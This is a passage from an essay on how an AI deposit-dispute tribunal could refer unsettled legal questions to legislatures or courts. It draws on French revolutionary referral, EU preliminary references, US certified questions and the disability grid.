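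The revolutionaries kept that idea and put an elected assembly in the king's place. They reasoned that if a statute expresses the will of the nation, a judge who decides what it means takes power from the voters. In November 1790 Isaac Le Chapelier, a leading deputy, called the case law of the courts "the most detestable of institutions". His complaint was close to the modern one about AI judges. The parlements were unelected, hard to remove and under no duty to explain their rulings, and they made rules for everyone.

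Ferrara, in *Questi fantasmi. Brevi considerazioni intorno allo strumento del référé législatif*, treats the French procedure as the extreme form of a wish for legal certainty that goes with distrust of interpretation. But the two can conflict, because people who want certainty need a prompt answer, and a rule that only the legislature may answer can leave them waiting for years.

### The optional and the compulsory referral

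The National Assembly created the optional referral in its law of 16–24 August 1790 on the courts. Article 12 banned judges from making general rulings and required them to turn to the legislature whenever they thought it necessary "either to interpret a law or to make a new one". Any judge could do this in the middle of any case, and the parties then had to wait.

The compulsory referral came a few months later, in the law that set up the Tribunal de cassation, the ancestor of France's highest ordinary court. The Assembly did not want the Tribunal to develop the law. Its job was to quash judgments that openly contradicted the text of a statute, and it needed only to cite that text as its reason. It could not decide the dispute itself, so after quashing a judgment it sent the case to another court of the same rank as the first.

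Suppose a landowner in Burgundy claimed a yearly payment from a farmer, and the farmer replied that the Assembly had abolished it along with other feudal dues. A court ruled for the landowner, the Tribunal quashed the judgment, and the same thing happened at a second court. If a third court also ruled for the landowner and the farmer complained again, the Tribunal had to refer the question to the legislature. The legislature would issue a decree declaring what the law meant, and the Tribunal had to apply it to the farmer's case. Under the constitution of 1795, the question went to the legislature after only one quashed judgment, if a second court ruled the same way as the first.

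Disagreement between courts triggered the compulsory referral, much as a circuit split can prompt the US Supreme Court to take a case. Three courts and the Tribunal had to disagree over the same dispute before it reached the deputies. Judges could make an optional referral whenever they were in doubt.

### A flood of questions and few answers

Judges used the optional referral freely. Legal historians describe a flood of requests that the legislature took no interest in and often did not answer, but they usually give no total, so the number is hard to estimate. Some questions that reached the deputies had little to do with the meaning of a statute. While the Assembly was still writing the constitution, a justice of the peace in Calvados, in Normandy, stopped a contractor from digging up a field for road repairs that the local authority had approved. The authority asked the minister how to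 cancel the justice's order, and the minister asked the Assembly. The deputies handling the matter replied that the constitution did not yet cover the point.

The inheritance law of 17 nivôse year II (6 January 1794) required equal shares among heirs and applied to every death since July 1789, so it reopened thousands of family settlements. The Convention, France's legislature at the time, made a serious attempt to answer questions about the law, issuing decrees in March and August 1794 that replied to long lists of them. In 1795 lawmakers withdrew the backdating, which raised new questions about estates that families had already divided twice.

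The matter was still unsettled in September 1798, when Jacqueminot reported to the Council of Five Hundred, the lower house, on a referral from the Tribunal de cassation about the meaning and effects of several articles of the same law. *Rapport fait par Jacqueminot* fills more than thirty printed pages. By then the law was over four years old and the Convention that passed it had been gone for three. The deputies were interpreting another assembly's work, as a court would have done, but without a court's daily practice. Their position no longer matched the old maxim that defenders of referral relied on, that whoever makes a law should interpret it.

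The legal historian Yves Hufteau thought the main reason for the collapse was the kind of question judges sent to the legislature. A judge who decides whether an old payment counts as "feudal" is classifying a fact, but also helping to settle what the word means in the statute. The judges sensed this, and Hufteau thought they were right. Once they treated classification as interpretation, they could send almost any case to the legislature. The same would happen in the deposit tribunal, where deciding whether a charger or a scuffed skirting board is "damage" is also classification. Software instructed to refer every question of interpretation would have no obvious point at which to stop referring cases.

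### How the work went back to the judges

The Tribunal de cassation gradually took on the work of interpreting statutes. At first it quashed judgments that contradicted a statute outright, then those that misapplied one, and eventually those that misinterpreted one. It also gave longer reasons, so other courts could learn from them. The Tribunal, which the Assembly had set up to suppress judge-made law, thus became its main source. In 1800 a reform of the courts ended the compulsory referral to the legislature and let all the Tribunal's sections sit together when a second court defied its ruling.

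The Civil Code of 1804 ended the optional referral. Under article 4, a judge who refuses to decide on the pretext that the law is silent, obscure or insufficient can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Article 5 forbids judges to decide cases by laying down general rules. Together, the two articles, both still in force in France, require a judge to answer every open question that a case depends on, but the answer formally settles only that case.

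Jean-Étienne-Marie Portalis, one of the Code's draftsmen, explained the change in his preliminary address on the draft. He wrote that a code is no sooner finished than "a thousand unexpected questions" come before the judges, because laws stay as written while people never stop acting. He also attacked referral, comparing it to the rescripts of Roman emperors, who sent written answers to judges and litigants in the middle of their disputes. He argued that a legislator who intervenes in a private dispute can be misled as easily as a court. He thought a cautious judge, open to correction, was less dangerous than an independent power that answered to no one.

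Conseil d'État (2015) recalls that Jean Foyer, a later chairman of the National Assembly's law committee, also thought of rescripts when he asked whether advisory opinions from the highest courts, a milder kind of referral, were compatible with the ban on general rulings.

Nobody had yet settled who should win when lower courts kept defying the highest one, and France tried three answers in thirty years.

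| Law | What happened after the highest court had quashed two judgments in the same case |
|---|---|
| 1807 | The government interpreted the statute, in the form of a regulation |
| 1828 | The third court decided the case as it saw fit, and the government was to propose an interpretive law at the next session of parliament |
| 1837 | The third court had to follow the highest court on the point of law |

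The 1807 law kept interpretation away from judges but also took it from the legislature. The 1828 law returned it to parliament and removed one of Portalis's objections, because the new statute came after the case and could not decide it. But until parliament acted, every new litigant could litigate the same question again, and the highest court could lose each time. The 1837 law ended the experiment after 47 years.

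### Prussia's law commission

The Prussian General Code of 1794 had more than 19,000 paragraphs because its drafters hoped to leave judges little to interpret. A judge who still found a provision's meaning doubtful had to put the question to a law commission in Berlin without naming the parties. The commission's answer bound him in that case, but the parties kept their usual right of appeal. If he found no provision that applied, he decided by the Code's general principles and reported the gap to the head of the justice department.

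The commission looks better designed than the French system in several ways. Its members were lawyers, it had no other political business, and it considered legal questions without the parties' names. Even so, the king withdrew the duty to refer in 1798, four years after the Code came into force. From then on, judges interpreted the Code themselves and reported their doubts so that the government could amend the law later.

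That last arrangement deserves more notice than it gets. The judge decides the case immediately and can still refer any doubt about the rule to someone with the power to rewrite it. The French law of 1828 also sent the question to lawmakers after the case was over, so in both systems the referral no longer delayed the dispute that prompted it.

### Which failures would a machine repeat?

The volume of questions would be a worse problem with software than it was with judges. A judge in 1791 had to notice a doubt, write it out by hand and accept that his case would stall, which must have discouraged some of them. Software can write a well-drafted question in seconds. If the deposit tribunal sent Parliament every claim picked out by the fairly good novelty flag imagined earlier, it would send 5,425 a year. The House of Commons sits on roughly 150 days a year, so MPs would receive about 36 questions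 each sitting day, 33 of them false alarms.

Sorting the claims would help a great deal, and AI tools could do much of it. They could group claims that raise the same question, drop those that a court has already answered, and write up each remaining question once. If the 450 true referrals came down to 100 different questions and the Commons debated each for half an hour, the debates would take 50 hours, or more than six full sitting days. That is a lot of parliamentary time for one kind of small dispute. Parliament could save time by answering questions in batches, as the Convention did in 1794, but they would then have to wait for the next batch.

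Delay is harder to fix. If Parliament took two years over chargers, as it did over *Superstrike*, and the tribunal held the cases back, 80 tenants and their landlords would be waiting by the end. Software can speed up drafting, but drafting is rarely the main cause of such a delay, because ministers have to find a place for the clause in a bill and both Houses have to pass it. The later Prussian rule avoids the wait by having the court decide first and report afterwards. In an automated tribunal, the software would make that decision, and its decisions would gain weight through repetition, so the report would need a deadline for a reply.

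Software could also hide the parties better than a Prussian judge could. It could strip out names and addresses, merge the facts of 40 disputes and send Parliament a general question about chargers. Legislators would then not know whose money was at stake, so private favours and grudges could not sway them. This would do less about Portalis's other worry, that interested people mislead the legislator. A letting agent with thousands of flats would still know that the answer mattered to it, and it could afford to lobby. Parliament could reduce the pressure by applying its answers only to later claims, as in 1828. But then the tenant who raised the question would gain nothing from the answer, even if her case had stalled while she waited for it.

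Of these problems, the impossibility of foreseeing every case depends least on who asks the legislature for an interpretation. Suppose Parliament replies that a fixture installed with the landlord's written consent is not damage. The next tenants will ask whether a text message from the letting agent is written consent, and whether it covers a charger that cracked the wall during installation. Each answer is another text to interpret. AI drafting tools might ease this problem more than the others. Before MPs voted, a program could invent 10,000 fixtures disputes, apply the draft clause to each and list those where the result was unclear. The drafters could then fix some of the gaps in an afternoon.

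The program might still classify "written consent" as clear because it had settled on one reading without seriously considering another. It could invent disputes only from what it had learned, so a model trained before tenants owned chargers would probably have invented disputes about television brackets. Portalis's point about people who never stop acting applies to what a program can foresee as well as to what a legislator can. The program would also never refer the lawn claims, because the text raises no doubt about them.

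### How often does Congress correct the courts?

The French deputies were occupied with a revolution and a war, and a settled legislature might do better. The United States has the longest record. Congress cannot interpret a statute during a lawsuit, but it can pass a new one if it dislikes how the Supreme Court has read the old one. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, counted every such override they could find, including statutes that rejected the Court's ruling outright, those under which the same case would have come out differently, and those that changed the outcome only for later cases.

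They found 286 overrides of 275 decisions over 45 years, or about six a year across all federal law. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell sharply after 1998. Congress could also correct several decisions in one statute, as in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which overrode as many as twelve.

The great majority of overrides were routine updates with support from both parties, though most people have heard only of the angry ones, in which Congress accuses the Court of misreading it. The routine updates often passed years or decades after the ruling, and in two cases centuries after. They also declined the most after 1998. For legal change, this is more worrying than the loss of angry overrides, because an outdated rule about deposits would need an update far more often than a rebuke.

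The number of overrides counted depends on the method. Richard Hasen, a law professor, searched the reports that congressional committees publish with bills, as Eskridge had done in a 1991 study, and found that overrides had dropped steeply after 1991. Christiansen and Eskridge point out that committee reports had become a poor guide to major laws by then. They also searched a legal database for rulings marked as superseded by statute, checked each lead, and found many more overrides from the 1990s. Hasen and Buatti replied with a count, described on Election Law Blog, of cases in which Congress knowingly overrode the Court, and found that these had shrunk to "a trickle". The two sides disagree about the 1990s, but much less about later years.

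Both blame the decline in overrides on the growing distance between the parties, according to SCOTUSblog. Christiansen and Eskridge expected a recovery because interest groups, agencies and the states would press Congress to update ageing statutes. They proposed *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013) as a test of their view. The decision had narrowed protection against harassment at work, and it had several features that usually go with an override. They wrote that if Congress left it alone for the rest of the decade, that would suggest a lasting decline, and Congress did leave it alone. The Intercept (2020) still described overrides as a neglected tool, though it relied on the same study rather than a new count.

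A low override rate does not prove that Congress is incapable of more, because it may be content with most of the Court's readings. According to Law & Liberty's *Constitutional Overrides?*, studies usually find that Congress overrides fewer than 10 percent of decisions about the meaning of statutes. But when the Supreme Court under William Rehnquist struck down 41 federal laws as unconstitutional, Congress responded with an override in 12 cases, or 29 percent, even though constitutional rulings should be harder to get around. The most likely explanation is that legislators notice when a court strikes down their law but often miss it when a court changes its meaning through interpretation. Twelve cases are few, but they fit the French experience, in which deputies had the power to respond but seldom took an interest.

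Legislators also choose which rulings to override by preference. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* draws on overrides from 1946 to 1990 and reports that Congress was more likely to act the further a ruling was from the political views of the members with decisive votes. Christiansen and Eskridge add that federal agencies were visibly involved in 70 percent of overrides and got what they wanted in three-quarters of those. Very few overrides helped poor people or prisoners, while businesses, state governments and women's groups did well. Tenants disputing £300 would be a low priority, even if a machine had stated their question clearly.

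Christiansen and Eskridge suggest a small form of legislative referral. If six of the nine justices certified an issue to Congress, and committees in both chambers then approved a bill on it, each chamber would have to vote without the usual opportunities for delay. They also want staff to check how a change in one statute affects the wording of others, but doubt that anyone could search the whole federal code each time. That doubt was fair in 2014, but a language model could now make a first pass overnight. AI would directly improve a legislature's answers here, though the bill would still need a majority.

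Passing the statute may not finish the job, since courts often go on relying on precedents that Congress has overridden, according to Judicature.

Legislating is hard in the United States because a divided Congress can block almost anything. A British government normally controls the Commons and its timetable, but even there ministers would probably answer 100 questions a year by regulation, which Parliament barely debates. In France, too, interpretation passed to the government in 1807. Christiansen and Eskridge predicted that American agencies would fill the space Congress had left, although the Supreme Court made that harder in 2024 when it stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. In the deposit tribunal, the minister's officials could settle the charger question within weeks. But they would be writing the rules for a tribunal that their own department had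 set up to save money, and an answer that led to fewer human hearings would suit them.

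## Could a machine refer a new question to a human court?

Ministers' officials would have a stake in the answer to the charger question, so the deposit tribunal might do better to ask a court. The software would stop when it reached a point of law that no human had settled, send the question to judges and apply their answer to the claim. Courts already refer questions to one another. The most used procedure is the European Union's preliminary reference, in which a national court asks the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what a piece of EU law means before deciding its own case. American, French and German courts have similar procedures. All of them depend on a judge choosing to ask, or on a higher court agreeing to answer.

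### One question, 27 months

The CJEU's *Case C-767/23 Remling* (2026) began with A.M., a Moroccan man whose wife and children are Dutch. The Netherlands refused him a residence permit in October 2019 because he already had one in Spain. He lost in the district court and appealed to the Council of State, the last court for Dutch immigration cases, arguing that the district court had misread an earlier CJEU ruling.

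Under Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, any national court may refer a question of EU law to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) if it needs the answer to decide its case. Private arbitrators generally cannot refer questions. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must refer the question, with three exceptions that the CJEU set out in CILFIT (1982): the answer would make no difference to the case, the CJEU has already given the answer, or the answer is so obvious that no reasonable doubt remains.

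The Council of State thought the CJEU had already answered A.M.'s point. Dutch law let the council dismiss such an appeal in a few standard sentences, but the council was unsure whether it could do so without naming the exception it relied on. In December 2023 it paused the case and referred that question to the CJEU. A.M., four governments and the European Commission submitted arguments. The CJEU held a hearing in March 2025, and an advocate general, who advises the court independently, gave an opinion that June. On 24 March 2026 the CJEU ruled that a court whose decisions cannot be appealed must explain, specifically and concretely, why an exception applies.

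The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the dispute to the national court, so A.M.'s appeal went back to the Council of State more than six years after the refusal. The CJEU's answer also binds other national courts that face a similar issue, according to its press release, *A national court or tribunal of last instance must always give reasons* (2026).

The exception for obvious answers causes the most trouble, because a judge can always find a point obvious. The CJEU restated it in 2021, in a dispute over a contract to clean Italian railway stations. According to the CJEU's summary, *The Court clarifies its case-law in Cilfit* (2021), a last court must be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the other countries' last courts and to the CJEU. The possibility of several readings isn't enough to create a reasonable doubt, but a judge who learns that other courts have disagreed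 must be particularly careful. The advocate general, Michal Bobek, had wanted looser exceptions. According to Verfassungsblog's *In the Courts the CJEU does not Trust?* (2021), the old ones were practically unworkable, but the CJEU largely kept them. In *Cilfit still fits* (2022), Millet identifies two visible changes: a slightly different test of obviousness and a new duty to give reasons for not referring.

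Software could do part of this work better than a judge. It could compare a law's 24 language versions and search for conflicting rulings in every member state within minutes. It is less suited to predicting what other judges would find obvious, because a model may be confident after evaluating only one reading.

### Who asks, and how often

National courts sent 645 references in 2025, including those that went on to a junior court, according to *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* by Gaudissart, the court's deputy registrar. The cases the senior court closed took 16.9 months on average, slightly less than the year before.

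Italian courts sent the senior court 110 references, half of them in February, mainly because judges hearing many challenges to removal orders wanted to know what counts as a "safe country of origin". Polish courts sent 63, most of them about consumer contracts. German courts sent 61, and more than 20 others to the junior court. French courts sent only 17, while Austria, with less than a seventh of France's population, sent 47. Length of membership can't explain the gap between France and Austria. Ovádek finds in *Judicial Proceedings in the European Union* that countries with longer membership have sent more references in total, but France was a founder and Austria joined in 1995. The counts don't prove that French judges refer too little, since nobody knows how many open questions came before them.

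Most references come from courts that could choose whether to refer. The CJEU's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice* shows that courts below the highest level have sent 68 percent of Germany's references since the procedure began, and 73 percent of Italy's. Some of the most important references came from tiny claims. In the early 1960s a Milan lawyer refused to pay an electricity bill of 1,925 lire, about three dollars. The small-claims judge referred a question to the CJEU, which held in *Costa v ENEL* (1964) that European law overrides national law.

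Since October 2024 the General Court, the junior court, has answered references in six technical areas, including VAT, customs and compensation for delayed passengers. It received 65 in 2025, fewer than officials had predicted, according to the CJEU's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court*. Its first five judgments took 10.9 months on average, though none had a hearing or an advocate general's opinion. The senior court keeps any request that raises a separate question about the treaties or fundamental rights. It can also review a General Court answer that seriously threatens the consistency of EU law, as Mondaq's *Partial transfer of preliminary reference procedures to the General Court* explains. Eighteen of the 65 references concerned passengers. An air passenger's claim is usually worth €250 to €600, so claims about as small as the charger deduction do reach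 Luxembourg.

### Asking Florida about Florida law

American federal courts often have to apply the law of a state. If the state's courts have not ruled on a point, the federal judges must predict what its highest court would say. The deposit software does roughly the same thing when it decides about a charger. Almost every state lets federal judges send its highest court a certified question instead of predicting the answer. The usual conditions are that the answer could decide the case and that no state precedent already settles the question.

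*Lehman Brothers v. Schein* shows that a court can wrongly predict how another court would rule. Shareholders of a Florida restaurant company sued in New York over a tip that let investment funds sell their shares before bad results came out. No Florida case covered the point, but two of three federal appeal judges predicted that Florida would make those who had used the tip liable to the company. In 1974 the US Supreme Court told the appeal court to consider asking the Florida Supreme Court, remarking that New York judges were outsiders to Florida law. The appeal court asked, and in 1975 the Florida Supreme Court gave the opposite answer.

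The justices let the federal court decide whether to ask the state court. State courts can refuse the question, and when they accept it, the parties often wait many months for an answer.

A federal appeal court can also certify a question to the US Supreme Court, but the justices have accepted only a handful since the 1940s and apparently none since 1981. In 2009 the Fifth Circuit's judges split evenly over whether it was too late to prosecute a man for a 1964 kidnapping in Mississippi, and they certified the question. The justices dismissed it, although two of them objected that it was important. The justices prefer to choose their own cases, and appeal courts have little reason to keep sending questions that go unanswered. A court that took questions from the deposit tribunal would therefore need a duty to answer each one or explain its refusal.

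### Opinions and lead cases

In 1991 France introduced the *saisine pour avis* (request for an opinion), a milder version of the old legislative referral in which ordinary courts send questions to the Cour de cassation instead of the legislature. A judge may refer a question that is new, raises a serious difficulty and arises in many disputes. The Cour has three months to reply, and its opinion doesn't bind the judge who asked.

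In 2019 two labour courts asked whether a cap on compensation for unfair dismissal was compatible with an international labour convention. The Cour replied quickly, in July that year, that it was. Some labour courts refused to follow the opinion, and the Cour did not settle the matter until it confirmed its view in a judgment in May 2022, almost three years later. Software would follow an opinion as soon as someone set it to, so an opinion's lack of binding force would matter less in the deposit tribunal than it does in France.

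The condition that a question must arise in many disputes would be easier for software to check than for a French judge, because software can count similar claims and the judge has to guess. The charger question would meet this condition, but a tenant whose question comes up only once would still need to appeal.

Under Germany's lead-decision procedure, once the Federal Court of Justice has chosen a lead case, lower courts may put similar claims on hold after hearing the parties, unless one of them objects for weighty reasons. The ruling does not formally bind the lower courts, but they can expect to be reversed on appeal if they ignore it. In the Facebook case, the court chose its lead case on 31 October 2024 and ruled on 18 November, so claims on hold waited less than three weeks, although the lead case had already been through two lower courts.

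### Writing and arguing the charger question

A procedure for the deposit tribunal could combine the French conditions, the EU's binding answer and the German practice of pausing similar claims. For each claim, the software would look for a human ruling on the disputed point. If it found none, it would write a short file with the facts, the relevant statute or lease clause, the competing readings and the number of other claims raising the same point. A panel of three judges would accept the question or return it with a reason.

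Suppose, as before, that the open claims come down to 100 different questions a year. If a panel of three judges spent two days on each, it could handle them all in a year. By comparison, five judges would spend a year on 2,000 appeals to find ten open claims. The panel would save time because the software had already sorted and grouped the claims, so the estimate depends on the software doing that well. Even so, 100 questions from one kind of small dispute would be nearly a sixth of the number the whole EU sends to Luxembourg each year.

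Whoever words the question can influence the answer. The same dispute could be put as "May a landlord recover the cost of removing a wall fitting?", which invites a yes, or as "Must a tenant pay to remove an improvement that the landlord agreed to?", which invites a no. The CJEU often restates the question it receives, as it did in *Remling*. The software could show its draft to both parties and attach any rewording they proposed, and the judges could reword the question themselves.

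The four governments argued in *Remling* because the answer would bind their own courts. But landlords and tenants wouldn't know that a question about chargers affected them unless the tribunal told them, so it should notify their associations of every question the panel accepts. It should also pay an advocate for each side. Property118's figures imply about 4.6 million protected deposits, so an annual levy of 10p on each would raise about £460,000. With 100 questions a year, that is £4,600 a question, which might pay for a day or two of work for each side. A 50p levy would raise £23,000 a question, enough to research how landlords and tenants deal with chargers in practice.

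### What happens to everyone else's claim?

The tribunal also needs a way to handle cases that arrive while judges consider a question. The table shows how many claims would be on hold when the answer came if the tribunal held all those raising the same point. The last column is for a question that arises 2,000 times a year.

| Length of wait taken from | Months | Charger claims on hold | Claims on hold for the commoner question |
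|---|---|---|---|
| The French time limit for an opinion | 3 | 10 | 500 |
| The General Court's first judgments | 10.9 | 36 | about 1,800 |
| The Court of Justice's average in 2025 | 16.9 | 56 | about 2,800 |
| *Remling* | 27 | 90 | 4,500 |

A wait of three months seems tolerable for a disputed £300, especially if the tribunal immediately released the rest of the deposit, which would be £875 on an average deposit. For most tenants, a wait of 27 months would be worse than a wrong answer.

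The tribunal could instead decide the claims provisionally and correct them later. Tenants who need the money for their next flat might want that, and the German rule on weighty reasons suggests letting them ask for it. But provisional decisions would probably become the norm if everyone could get them, and after a year or two landlords would treat them as the law.

Grouping the claims would spare the judges a surge like Italy's, where courts sent about 55 references in one month. But the panel would learn little about houses or shared car parks from a file built around one flat. The software should attach the claims on hold whose facts differ most, including one that favours each side. The panel would also need the German court's power to answer the question even if a letting agent paid off the tenant in the lead claim.

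### An answer that software can apply

The CJEU usually answers in a sentence or two about what a provision allows or forbids, and the national judge applies that to the facts, which even judges find difficult. In the railway-cleaning dispute, Italy's Council of State asked its first questions in 2017 and had an answer in 2018. The parties then wanted it to ask more, and it referred further questions in 2019, which the CJEU answered in 2021.

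Suppose the panel says that a charger is not damage "where the landlord has reasonably agreed to it". The software would have to decide what counts as reasonable agreement in every later claim. It would do so the same way each time, so its interpretation would become the rule. The panel would do better to list conditions, apply them to a dozen claims, some that meet them and some that don't, and state what it has left open. For example, it might rule that a landlord cannot deduct for a charger if he or his agent consented in writing and the installation left no cracks. It might add that it has not decided about chargers fitted without consent. The tribunal could check that the software gets the dozen claims right, and the software would refer any claim that raised a question the panel had left open.

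English judges are reluctant to decide hypothetical cases, partly because nobody with a real stake argues them. Choosing the dozen from the claims on hold would answer much of that objection.

Narrow answers would bring more questions back to the panel, while broad ones would let the software settle points the judges had never considered. Narrow answers seem safer because new questions would at least reach a human.

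### When every point looks clear

A referral procedure would be useless if the software never referred anything. The workload of Dutch immigration judges illustrates the pressure not to refer. Between 2020 and 2023 they delivered 11,047 rulings, 85 percent of them in summary form. They told the CJEU that explaining every refusal to refer would be time-consuming, since litigants made numerous requests, some without any argument. A tribunal set up to save money would face the same pressure from the start. Its managers could shorten the average decision time by letting the software treat more points as clear, and nobody outside would notice. They would be less tempted if claims on hold during a referral did not count towards that average.

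*The Duty to State Reasons after Remling (C-767/23)* argues that unless judges give reasons, neither the parties nor a reviewing court can check whether they considered EU law properly. Guillermo Íñiguez, a researcher at Yale, told Courthouse News that the ruling might let litigants in some countries appeal against a refusal to refer a question.

Requiring courts to explain why they refuse to refer a question may do less to increase the number of questions. Sweden passed a law requiring this in 2006, after the European Commission began proceedings against it. It was the first country to do so, according to Nilsson's *Why National Courts Must Explain Non-Referral*. The CJEU's tables show 29 Swedish references from 2001 to 2005 and 28 from 2007 to 2011. References from all countries rose by nearly half between those periods, partly because twelve countries had joined the EU. The Swedish numbers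 are small and include courts that the law may not have covered, but there is no sign in them that the law led courts to refer more questions.

The duty to give reasons would probably restrain software even less. Writing reasons takes a judge time, and she may notice a doubt while doing it. A language model can quickly produce 100,000 fluent explanations of why a point is clear.

A better rule for software would drop the exception for obvious answers. The software could treat a point as settled only if it cited a human ruling that had decided it, and would have to refer everything else. A person can check a citation much more easily than a claim that something is obvious. The panel would receive some silly questions that no court has ever needed to decide, but it would have to answer each only once. The Court of Justice already uses short orders for references that are plainly inadmissible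 or whose answer is clear from its earlier rulings. Such orders accounted for 12 percent of the reference cases it closed in 2025.

The software might still wrongly apply a ruling on television brackets to chargers. To catch such errors, the tribunal could publish every point it treats as settled, along with the ruling behind each, and have judges check a random sample. Each point would appear once, no matter how many claims raised it, so a rare question would be as likely to be checked as a common one.

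### Penalties and tenants' requests

A state can be liable when its court of last resort wrongly fails to refer a question. In 2018 the CJEU found for the first time that a member state had broken EU law through such a failure, in a case about France's highest administrative court. People who suffer loss from a court's manifest breach of EU law can claim damages from the state, and Germany's constitutional court can set aside a judgment if the judges arbitrarily refused to refer. These remedies are rare and slow, and they depend on somebody noticing that a question should have been referred.

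A financial penalty might work better on whoever runs the software. The operator could be made to compensate everyone who lost money on a point it should have referred. Five years of wrong charger deductions would come to £60,000, while a reference costs about £4,600. If judges were as likely to rule for tenants as for landlords, the operator would save money by referring whenever it thought the chance of getting caught was above about 15 percent. The penalty would not give the operator a reason to refer a question that came up only once, with £300 at stake. It might also encourage the operator to refer everything, as French judges did in the 1790s, so the panel would need a quick way to return questions.

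Parties can supply some of the missing scrutiny. They can ask for a reference under Article 267, but the judge decides. Nilsson explains that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg treats an unexplained refusal as a breach of the right to a fair trial, but only if a party had asked for the reference. The Strasbourg court expects a fuller explanation when the request is more precise. It found against Lithuania, for example, because the judges had answered a very specific request only by saying that the law was clear. It does not check whether the national judges understood EU law correctly. Nilsson argues that courts of last instance should have to explain why they did not refer a question even when nobody asked them to. *Remling* goes part of the way, since they must now explain this if a party relied on EU law.

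In the deposit tribunal, a rule that rewards precise requests would help letting agents more than tenants. Letting any party force a referral would produce too many, because people would use free AI tools to write thousands of requests. A simpler right would let a tenant ask which human ruling decided her point. If the software couldn't name one, the question would go to the panel. If it cited the ruling on television brackets and she replied that her case was about a charger, a judge could compare the two in ten minutes. Two thousand such objections a year would take about 330 hours, roughly a fifth of one person's working year.

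A tenant who had let the grass grow would get less from this right, because the software would correctly cite the ruling that treats an unmown lawn as neglect, and the point would count as settled. National judges who doubt an answer the CJEU has already given may refer the question again, and the court has sometimes changed its mind. The deposit software would need someone else to raise that doubt, such as a tenants' association with evidence that most people now like long grass.

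## What did the US disability grid show about fixed rules for mass claims?

Officials can apply an outdated rule to a mass of claims from a table, without any software. Since 1978 the US Social Security Administration has decided many claims for disability benefits with a set of tables known as the grid. An official establishes four facts about the claimant, finds the row that matches them and reads off the answer, "disabled" or "not disabled". Like the US Sentencing Guidelines, the grid is a formula that humans apply, and it is old enough to have become outdated.

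### Five steps and 82 rows

American law pays disability benefits to people whose medical condition stops them doing their previous work and, given their age, education and experience, any other substantial work in the national economy. The work need not exist near the claimant's home, and it doesn't matter whether anyone would hire her. The Congressional Research Service's *The Social Security Administration's Use of Occupational Information in Disability Determinations* (2025) describes the five steps that officials follow:

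1. If the claimant is working and earns more than a set amount ($1,620 a month for most people in 2025), she is not disabled.
2. If she has no severe condition that will last at least a year or end in death, she is not disabled.
3. If her condition matches or equals one on an official list of impairments, she is disabled, whatever her age or work history.
4. If she can still do a job she held in the past five years, she is not disabled.
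5. If she can adjust to some other kind of work, she is not disabled. If she can't, she is.

After step 3, officials assess the most that the claimant can still do, day after day, in an ordinary job. They use the grid at step 5. Its three tables, in the Social Security Administration's *Appendix 2 to Subpart P of Part 404*, cover people who can manage at most sedentary, light or medium work. Each row combines one of those limits with an age bracket, a level of education and a type of work experience. Of the 82 rows, 17 lead to "disabled", and none of those 17 applies to anyone under 45.

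Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid, claimed benefits in 1979 because of a bad back and high blood pressure. An administrative law judge, who hears appeals inside the agency, found that her back ruled out her old job but that she could still do light work, which means lifting up to 20 pounds at times and up to 10 pounds often. She was 52, had a limited education and had done only unskilled jobs. Those facts matched row 202.10 of the grid, so the judge found her not disabled. If she had been 55, with the same other facts, she would have matched row 202.01 and been found disabled.

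The table gives the grid's results for people who, like Campbell, can read, left school between the seventh and eleventh grades and have done only unskilled work.

| Age | Can do at most sedentary work | Can do at most light work | Can do at most medium work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 49 | Not disabled | Not disabled | Not disabled |
| 50 to 54 | Disabled | Not disabled | Not disabled |
| 55 or over | Disabled | Disabled | Not disabled |

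A person's job prospects don't drop suddenly on their 55th birthday, so under the regulations, officials should not apply the grid's age brackets mechanically to someone who is a few days or months short of the next bracket.

Before 1978 the agency relied on vocational experts to testify at each hearing about whether there were jobs the claimant could do. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), critics often complained that these experts treated similar claimants differently. The agency also had a large caseload, with about 2.3 million claims in fiscal year 1981, more than 250,000 of which needed a hearing. The tables let the agency determine once, by regulation, what jobs existed and apply that finding to every claim. According to the agency's manual (Social Security Administration, 2024), their purpose is to make decisions at step 5 more consistent.

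Step 5 accounted for 47 percent of awards and 36 percent of refusals among 2022 applicants to Social Security Disability Insurance, the main programme. But officials use the tables more often as a guide than to settle the result, so the tables alone probably determine the result in fewer than a quarter of all claims.

### Heckler v. Campbell

Once a claimant shows that she cannot do her old job, the agency must show that she can do another, as the First Circuit's *Sherwin v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* explains. In Campbell's case the agency relied on the row and named no job. The Second Circuit, the federal appeal court in New York, held in 1981 that the agency had to name particular jobs and describe what they involved, so that a claimant had a chance to show she couldn't do them. Seven other federal appeal courts had accepted the tables, and the Supreme Court took the case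 to settle the conflict.

The Court reversed the Second Circuit, and all nine justices agreed that the tables were valid. Justice Lewis Powell's opinion divides step 5 into two questions. The first is what the claimant can still do, which depends on the individual, so the agency must hear her evidence. The second is what jobs exist for people with given abilities. Since this question is the same in every claim, the agency may answer it once by regulation.

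Normally, an official who relies on a fact that nobody has proved must give the other side a chance to dispute it. Powell held that an agency doesn't have to do this when it has fairly tested the fact while making a regulation. Requiring the agency to prove again at every hearing that jobs exist would only slow down an overburdened system.

The deposit tribunal could divide questions the same way. A table could fix how many years a carpet of each quality lasts, and a tenant could still argue that the stain was there before she moved in. Landlords and tenants would know in advance what a six-year-old carpet was worth, and nobody would need a carpet expert. But carpets and jobs change, so a table can become outdated. Powell's reasoning depends on a test of the facts in the 1970s, and his opinion does not address how long such a test remains valid.

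Besides counting jobs, the tables include a judgment, in their age brackets, about how hard it is to change occupation at 50 or 55. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled in 1982 that this varies from person to person, so a regulation could not settle it. The Supreme Court told the Eleventh Circuit to reconsider in light of Campbell's case, but the Eleventh Circuit reached the same conclusion in 1983. Claimants in those three states can try to prove that their age holds them back more than their bracket assumes. No other court challenge seems to have affected the tables themselves as directly.

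### Ways off the grid

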